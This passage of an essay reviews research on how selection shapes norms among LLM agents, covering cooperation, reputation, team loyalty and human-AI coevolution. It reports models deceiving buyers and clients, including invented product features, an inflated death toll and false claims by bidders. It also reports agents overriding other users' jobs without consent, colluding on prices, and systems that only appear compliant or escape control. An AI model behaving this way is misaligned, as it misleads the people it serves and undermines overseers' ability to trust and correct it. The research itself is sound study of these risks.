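*Altruism can proliferate through group/kin selection despite high random gene flow* (Schonmann, Vicente and Caticha, 2012) showed mathematically that altruism can spread when initially rare, despite realistic migration between groups, if individuals help only under certain conditions. An agent that stops helping a team of free-riders loses much less than one that helps regardless.

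People also compete within a company. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, writes a version of the Price equation with separate terms for selection between groups, selection among human staff, selection among AI agents, and the effects of staff and agents on one another's success. For example, an agent that makes a manager's results look good may spread through a firm because the manager is promoted, even if the agent loses the firm money. Competition between firms would work against such an agent, but more slowly.

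### Generosity over ten generations

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, put agents' strategies under selection. Twelve agents started with 10 units each and played 12 rounds in pairs. In each pair, one agent could give any part of its units to the other, which received double the amount. No two agents met twice, so an agent could gain from giving only if others gave to it because of its reputation. Before deciding, givers saw what the recipient had given in the previous round, what the recipient's partner in that round had given in the round before it, and so on for up to three steps.

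After each game, the richer half of the agents survived. Six newcomers then read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own. The researchers tested three models, with five runs of ten generations for each, and all the agents in a run used the same model.

Average wealth rose over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell with GPT-4o and changed little with Gemini 1.5 Flash. But cooperation did not build up in two of the five Claude runs. First-generation agents in those two runs gave away 44% and 47% of their units on average, compared with 50 to 54% in the other three. A small difference at the start may therefore determine whether a population develops cooperation, though five runs are too few to be sure.

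Selection did take place here, because poorer agents' strategies disappeared, but it may not explain the trend. Claude's newcomers were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, and GPT-4o's were often less generous. Claude may have written a more generous strategy each time, whoever survived. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they cannot rule this out, since they had no neutral version with randomly chosen survivors. In six generations of Claude's best run, but only two of GPT-4o's, survivors had given more than the agents that dropped out, which is some sign of selection.

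The agents competed individually within a single group, so under the F_ST condition generosity should decline. It could grow because agents with a reputation for generosity received more from others, whereas the condition assumes that cooperators always do worse than their neighbours. With the record shortened to one step, Claude's agents cooperated less and Gemini's small improvement disappeared. What agents can learn about one another therefore seems to matter at least as much as how they divide into groups.

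### Winning by misleading

Honesty is harder to reward, because the record that buyers see doesn't show which lies succeeded. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote two versions of each sales pitch, campaign statement or social media post about a news story, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o mini chose between them. One method trained the models on only the winning version. A second method also trained them to predict what the audience had thought of each version.

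Harmful content increased in nine of ten comparisons. Some pitches invented product features, such as describing a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention silicone. One post raised a bombing's death toll from at least 78 to 80.

The largest increase was 189%, for disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, but in absolute terms this was a rise from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%. In Llama's posts, disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. Misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose from 0.9% to between 1.3% and 1.4%, but the training hardly improved Qwen's chance of making a sale, so these false claims did little to win over customers. Llama did gain sales from the training, with human judges preferring the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons.

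El and Zou selected among messages during training, not among competing models. They compared the trained models with the originals, so some of the change could have come from further training of any kind. Training another copy on randomly chosen messages would show how much the audience's preferences contributed to the change.

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 scenarios in which two agents bid for a client's contract. Each agent had a private list of its abilities, costs and limitations. The client, played by GPT-4o, saw only what the bidders said. A second copy of GPT-4o was given the true facts about the bidders and counted their false claims. After a session, an agent reviewed it and rewrote its own instructions.

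When their instructions said nothing about deception, the six models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, already made at least one false claim in 84–94% of sessions. After one rewrite, this rose to 90–98%. The share of turns containing a false claim rose more, from 64% to 78% for GPT-5. Win rates rose from 2–10% to 20–48%.

Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that once it is common, no rare alternative can displace it. Their experiment does not test this, because every agent rewrote only its own instructions and no population of agents grew or shrank. The experiment also does not show that lying produced the victories, since a rewrite could make a bid clearer and better aimed as well as less truthful.

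They also asked some agents to rewrite their instructions towards honesty. Gemini then won every contract, but this does not show that honesty helps bidders win. False claims appeared in a smaller share of its turns, about 40%, but the total number of false claims per session rose to more than five, compared with under four after an unguided rewrite. The client could not check any of them, and no bidder had a reputation to lose. Bidders might lose work for the same behaviour in a market with references and returning customers.

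### Rivalry between teams and loyalty to users

*Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025) tested whether language models show a pattern that Efferson and colleagues found in simulated human groups, where cooperation is highest when repeated interaction is combined with rivalry between groups. Six agents played a prisoner's dilemma over many rounds, either as individuals, in two teams of three that played only against each other, or in two teams of three whose members played everyone. The table gives the average rate of cooperation.

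| Model | Repeated play only | Team rivalry only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Phi4 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Cogito | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.55 |

Qwen3 and Phi4 fit the theory, but Cogito does not. Tonini and Galke suggest that Cogito understood the game less well, since it did worse on questions about the rules and its opponents.

The instructions explain much of this. Agents playing as individuals were told to maximise their own score, agents in the rivalry version their team's score, and agents in the combined version both. According to the rules in the prompt, two teammates earned their team 6 points if both cooperated, 5 if one did and 2 if neither did. An agent that wanted a high team score should therefore cooperate with teammates, and agents met teammates only in the combined version. Most of the extra cooperation was between teammates.

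Cooperation with unidentified opponents in the first round of a match also rose, from 0.27 to 0.39 for Qwen3 and from 0.29 to 0.43 for Phi4. But two of each agent's five possible opponents were teammates, so cooperating with an unidentified opponent had become more advantageous. The models' weights never changed and no agent replaced another, so the experiment involved no selection and measures only the agents' response to instructions and incentives.

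Agents that share a model do not always share a goal. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each user a separate agent and had the agents share something scarce, such as a computing budget, a clinic's calendar or a group food order. In all four settings, these teams did worse than a single agent that served all the users. With the computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible value, and the single agent achieved 64%. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%.

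The share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything with the budget fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16. In 58% of runs of the tasks with group orders and bookings, Opus 5 teams made at least one claim about a person that their information did not support.

Paliskara and colleagues did not apply selection either, but their results show that the calculation about teams of copies is incomplete. An F_ST of 1 helps cooperation only if buyers keep or drop the whole team according to its joint result. If each user judges only their own agent, the agents compete with one another even though their weights are identical.

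### When people change too

People also change their behaviour in response to the AI they use, and three mathematical models from 2026 describe those changes over a longer period. None of the three involved tests of actual AI systems.

In *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026), people choose between a "moral AI", which can only cooperate, and an AI that can also cheat. Some people are selfish. Others are conditional cooperators, who value mutual cooperation for its own sake but will not cooperate with someone they expect to cheat. People cannot see each other's type, but they can see which AI each person uses.

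Suppose two cooperators who meet earn 3 each, two cheats who meet earn 1 each, and a cheat who meets a cooperator earns 5 while the cooperator earns 0. Conditional cooperators value mutual cooperation at 6 instead of 3. Without AI, they cooperate only if at least half of the population is like them. If only 30% are, everyone cheats and earns 1.

When the moral AI is introduced in Ao and Wu's model, just over half of the conditional cooperators adopt it in equilibrium, because other conditional cooperators will cooperate with someone who cannot cheat. Conditional cooperators now earn about 1.10 on average. Selfish people keep the unconstrained AI, exploit those who have adopted the moral one, and earn 1.64. Both types earn more on average than before, although people who adopt the moral AI earn only 0.9, which they accept because they value cooperation itself. Selfish people gain the most,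 so they become more common. Once conditional cooperators have fallen to a sixth of the population, the moral AI is no longer worth adopting, so nobody uses it.

The outcome can change if people are free to refuse a partner. In one equilibrium, both selfish people and cooperators use the moral AI and refuse to deal with anyone who does not. Selfish people then no longer gain more than cooperators, so nothing selects against cooperators. But selfish people still do better in other equilibria.

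In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) treat aligned behaviour as a kind of insurance. An AI lineage (a model and its descendants) can use its resources to copy itself or to provide services to people. Copies share weights and infrastructure, so one failure can disable every copy, and people may prefer to restore the ones that helped them.

Suppose that copies which serve only themselves triple each year but vanish in a year with a failure, while helpful copies double every year because people restore them. Over ten years with one failure, a purely self-serving lineage dies out and a purely helpful one grows about 1,000-fold. A lineage that divides its copies equally between the two behaviours each year grows about 3,800-fold. In this example, selection therefore favours partial helpfulness over complete helpfulness or none.

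This advantage depends on people knowing which systems helped them and on AI needing their support. It weakens if AI systems learn to repair themselves, or if they become so numerous that each receives little human support. People may also stop checking, because the person who checks does the work and everyone else shares the benefit. People who judge by early alignment can therefore overestimate how much will last. Even if some lasts, it may be less than people need to survive alongside AI in Lo and Zhao's model.

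*Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) applies group selection to the human users of AI. Some users take advice from AI but still do most of the work themselves, while others let AI do it. The simulation assumes that letting AI do the work halves people's average learning errors and the variety of their results, while taking advice reduces errors by a fifth and variety by a twentieth.

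Populations that let AI do the work were ahead at first, but those that took its advice overtook them after 18 generations, because their greater variety produced more exceptional work to build on. Within a mixed population, however, letting AI do the work always won, because individuals copied whoever was doing better at the time. Taking advice could win only if groups with strong boundaries competed with each other. This is the same F_ST condition as before, applied to human habits instead of AI traits. The result depends heavily on the assumed reductions in error and variety.

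### Fairness, loyalty, punishment and honesty

Competition should favour fairness towards partners who can see an agent's record and choose someone else. The reputations in Vallinder and Hughes and the right to refuse in Ao and Wu both work this way. People who cannot choose are in a weaker position. In the computing-budget task, agents running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average. Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually produced more value than runs of the same scenario without it, so a laboratory that judged teams only by total output would tend to keep the models that override other people's work. Opus 5 also divided results among users more evenly than Sonnet 5 and the GPT models did, which total output does not measure.

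Loyalty to the team is the most likely of the four norms to spread wherever teams of copies compete as units. The F_ST condition includes no benefit for treating anyone outside the team well. Vallinder and Hughes warn that agents representing different firms might cooperate to fix prices at customers' expense. Pilgrim and colleagues cite an experiment in which two agents coordinated prices after another model gave them strategic advice.

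Buyers will probably select even more strongly for loyalty to themselves, because they notice when an agent neglects their interests. *Worse Together* shows how this can harm a group when nobody takes responsibility for the shared resource. Whether agents are loyal to the user, the other agents or a whole company depends on who decides which agents to keep.

The case that competition would favour punishment is weaker. Vallinder and Hughes let agents spend units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's units. Claude's agents became richer on average with this option but used it in only 0.06% of encounters. Gemini's agents used it in 14% and became much poorer. A team of identical cooperators has no free-riders to punish, and in a mixed market the punisher pays while everyone benefits. Few owners would choose an agent that spends their money on penalising strangers. Refusing to deal with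 a cheat costs less, so competition would probably favour refusal over the readiness to punish that many models showed in one-round games. Nobody has yet tested this by having punishing and non-punishing teams of models compete for survival.

Honesty does worst when buyers cannot check what they are told, as the contract bidders showed. But models can be very honest when the rules reward it. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) tested rules for assigning people to places, such as pupils to schools. When agents chose in random order, which gives nobody a reason to hide a preference, their reported preferences were almost perfectly truthful. Agents often misreported their preferences under the Boston mechanism, which considers everyone's first choices before any second choices, so someone who listed a popular school first and missed it may find their second choice already full.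 The same kind of agent can therefore look honest or dishonest depending on the market's rules.

### Rules that change the payoffs

Which norms competition favours would depend mostly on what buyers can observe, because they can reward only what they see. The Agent2Agent Protocol, a standard for communication between agents, requires each agent to publish a card with its identity, provider, version and capabilities. Ao and Wu point out that such a card does not certify how the agent will behave. If the card also included the results of independent tests, or a record of past contracts, buyers could avoid agents that mislead.

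More information does not help in every respect. In Ao and Wu's model, the moral AI loses its users sooner when people can see one another's AI only some of the time. Selection against cooperators then also stops sooner, so at least as many cooperators remain. Disclosure works better when people can also refuse a partner.

Audits and liability can make lying unprofitable. Suppose a false claim earns an agent's owner an extra 100, and audits expose one false claim in 20. Honesty then pays only if the fine is above 2,000. If audits expose half, a fine above 200 is enough. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive sales practices, and El and Zou think some pitches from their trained models could break that law. Liability gives a company a reason to drop a model that sells well by lying.

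Heavy penalties are a poor substitute for accurate evaluation. In Lo and Zhao's model, penalties favour real compliance only within a certain range. Self-serving systems still do better when penalties are too weak, but when penalties are too strong and evaluation is imperfect, the systems that spread are those that appear compliant or escape control.

Better procedures can fix some problems more effectively than penalties. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed group orders and bookings with Opus 5, 45.5% succeeded without any change. The success rate rose to 73.1% when the platform stopped an agent from completing a purchase until it had read its messages. In the clinic, clearer instructions about booking urgent patients raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the 84.3% of a single agent serving everyone. Agents that fail for such reasons may not need different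 norms, and replacing them with more competitive agents could make matters worse.

A buyer who audits an agent pays the full cost, but every other buyer benefits if dishonest agents disappear. This is the second-order free-rider problem that Turkana age-mates face when they decide whether to beat a coward. A platform or regulator could solve it by charging all buyers a small fee to fund audits.
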